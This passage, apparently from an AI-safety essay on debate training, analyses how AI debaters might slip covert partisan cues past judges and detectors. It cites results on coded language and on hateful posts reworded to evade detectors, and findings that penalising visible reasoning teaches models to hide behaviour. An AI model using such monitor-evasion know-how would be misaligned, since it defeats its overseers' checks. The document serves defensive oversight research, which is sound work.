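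de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, came closer to testing for identity cues. They studied two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. Experts on these communities looked at 3,050 words from each and judged whether hearing someone use the word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the speaker belonged to the community.

The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 64.4% for Stormfront and 80.0% for Incels. Some Incels words were easy to recognise because they reuse familiar parts, such as the "-cel" in "gymcel". Without those words, the Incels score fell to 71.0%. An argument about apartments that signals a group through ordinary words would give a detector even fewer clues.

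*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between finding more codes and raising fewer false alarms, in this case in Chinese customer reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the largest share of coded reviews but also raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best overall balance. The codes in the reviews didn't signal political groups, but designers would face the same trade-off when they set a detector's threshold.

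A detector could also guess the debater's apparent party from the whole speech instead of searching for specific terms. GPT-4o did this for Lee and colleagues, relying partly on everyday words. Such a detector could catch cues that nobody had listed, but it might also penalise ordinary words and reasons that one party uses more often.

### A hostile message can pass as a reasonable argument

A covert cue doesn't need a code word. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested detectors on hateful messages rewritten as reasonable-sounding arguments. They used a language model to make three increasingly subtle versions of each of 4,745 hateful posts.

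1. The model extracts the conclusion of the original post, for example that the town should expel a certain group.
2. It works backwards to a widely shared value and a claim about the group that together lead to this conclusion. The new text includes only the value and the claim, so the reader has to draw the conclusion.
3. For the next version, it replaces the group's name with a coded reference.
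4. For the subtlest version, it writes a social media post that hints at the message and denies any hostility, without naming the group.

While constructing the arguments, the researchers kept those that led most directly to the conclusion and passed a safety filter. This resembles the selection pressure that a debater would face from a judge and a detector, although the detectors they later tested had no influence on the texts. The table shows how often 12 detectors on average, and GPT-5-mini alone, flagged each version:

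| Version | Average of 12 detectors | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original post | 76.8% | 91.6% |
| Argument from a shared value | 43.5% | 70.4% |
| Coded group name | 32.9% | 49.4% |
| Hints and denials | 21.2% | 49.8% |

Detection was weakest on politics and social class, where, as Su and colleagues note, hostile posts often look like legitimate debate. A debater that replaced an open cue with an appeal to a shared value would likewise make the cue look like legitimate debate. But hostility and group membership are different, so we shouldn't expect the percentages to carry over directly.

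The subtlest posts may also have lost some of their original meaning. When human checkers read a sample of 500, a majority found a hostile message in only 64% of the posts. If every post that the detectors flagged was among that 64%, the average detector found about 33% of the hostile posts and GPT-5-mini found about 78%. GPT-5-mini is no longer a leading model, so current detectors might do better.

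The small model Qwen3-4B flagged 23.0% of the subtlest posts when given the posts alone, and 92.4% when the researchers added the argument's hidden premise. But a typical premise, such as "this group harms our community", is openly hostile, so the result shows that the model recognises hostility once someone spells it out. A detector would have to work out the premise itself, and it might attribute hidden motives to debaters that had none.

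The study didn't measure false alarms, and the penalty that designers need depends heavily on them. We can see this by putting rounded versions of the detection rates for the subtlest posts into the earlier formula, for a cue that adds 0.05 to the chance of winning. The false-alarm rates below are invented:

| Detector flags the cue | Detector flags neutral text | Penalty needed (λ) | Cost to a neutral debater |
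|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 5% | 0.31 | 0.016 |
| 21% | 20% | 5.00 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.17 | 0.033 |

A penalty could work well if the detector catches half of the covert cues and wrongly flags only one neutral speech in twenty. If it flags neutral speeches almost as often as speeches with cues, a penalty large enough to work would reduce a neutral debater's reward as much as losing a debate would.

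### How training can weaken a detector

Even these rates could be too optimistic, because none of the speakers in these studies learned from the detectors' decisions. A debater would learn from every flag, which could make the detector less reliable over time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied a similar problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller models to predict its scores. When they optimised a language model for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. This effect was weaker for larger predictors and for predictors trained on more data.

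More recent experiments, including Kenton and colleagues' training without an opponent, show the same danger. Skaf and colleagues (2025) and Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model when its visible reasoning reveals unwanted behaviour can teach it to hide the behaviour instead of stopping.

Debate gives designers one advantage over those who penalise a model's reasoning. A model can put its reasoning in a form that only it understands, but a debater's cue has to affect the judge. If the detector responds to every cue that affects her, the debater can't use an effective cue without being detected. Designers could therefore try to build a detector at least as sensitive as members of the judge's group, but this would be difficult because a cue may influence a judge who couldn't explain why she liked the speech.

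### Keeping the detector out of training

Designers can protect a detector by using it only for audits. They would run it on saved debates and never include its flags in the reward, so debaters would gain nothing by avoiding them. A sudden drop in flags would then be more likely to mean that the debaters had stopped using the cues the detector recognises.

An audit measures compliance without enforcing it. In the earlier example, a debater that faced no penalty would choose the open cue. The auditors would easily discover this, but they would have to fix it without penalising the flagged speeches, perhaps by changing the judge's instructions or the format of the debate.

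An audit also becomes unreliable if designers use its results to choose which debaters to keep. Suppose they train 20 debaters that all use covert cues, and the audit has a 90% chance of catching each one. If the audit's mistakes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one debater passes. Designers who kept training new debaters until one passed would be selecting for evasion, even though the audit's flags were never part of the reward.

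If designers want a penalty as well, they need one detector for training and a different one for audits. Elazar and Goldberg's fresh classifier recovered information that their training adversary had missed, which suggests a separate detector could help. The detectors in Su and colleagues' tests also differed in what they missed. Most did worse when a coded reference replaced the group's name, but Qwen3Guard, a model built for moderation, flagged 70.8% of these versions and 57.9% of the original posts. An audit detector from the same model family as the training detector might miss the same signals, so designers should check for this before relying on it.

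### Retraining the detector as debaters change

Designers can also update the detector periodically by collecting recent speeches, asking members of different political groups which ones sound partisan, and training it on their answers.

Displacement can end when the remaining cues add too little to the chance of winning. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the detector flags neutral text 5% of the time and any new cue 10% of the time. A new cue then beats neutral text only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.025. A debater might start with a cue that adds 0.05 and switch to one that adds 0.04 after the designers update the detector. If the next best cue adds only 0.02, another update would make neutral text the best choice.

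This works only if debaters run out of strong cues and the detector keeps catching old ones. Otherwise, a debater could return to an earlier cue once the detector stops catching it. The designers would also have to keep false alarms low. As they add more phrases and examples to the training data, the detector may start to flag ordinary arguments about property or housing need, which would give debaters less reason to write neutral text.

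Some evidence suggests that new data helps detectors. de Kock and colleagues gave a classifier extra training on millions of forum posts, which raised its macro-F1 by up to 5.2 points on two tests of radical content. Posts from one extremist movement could help it recognise content from another. In a separate test, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of Incels terms when given only the term and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given fuller instructions and ten example posts. A detector may therefore need only a few examples to learn a new code once someone has noticed it. The forum users weren't trying to evade this classifier, so the experiments can't show whether debaters or detectors would adapt faster.

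Designers of a debate system would have better data than moderators who monitor strangers, because they could see every speech and vote and recruit judges from both parties. If conservative judges began to favour speeches with a certain kind of example and progressive judges didn't, the designers could investigate that kind of example before anyone recognised it as a cue. To detect such a difference, they would have to show both groups comparable speeches and collect enough votes to distinguish it from chance.

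### Penalties on features that a program can count

A penalty is much safer when a program can measure the feature exactly, as with Kenton and colleagues' word limit. With perfect detection and no false alarms, *q* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the condition for a penalty to work becomes

λ > *g*

If an exact test could identify the open cue in the earlier example, any penalty above 0.08 would make neutral text the better choice, and neutral debaters would lose nothing.

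To use such penalties, designers need features that they can define without interpretation and that honest debaters don't need. They could ban party names, limit the number of examples or require each speech to follow a template. A list of party names would catch "as a Republican" but miss "people like us", and any exception for factual references would again require interpreting the text.

Exact penalties don't prevent debaters from shifting to features that nobody counts. With party names banned, the debater in the example would still gain 0.05 from its covert cue. A tighter format could leave less room for such cues, but even a debater allowed only one example per speech could use it to tell the retired electrician's story.
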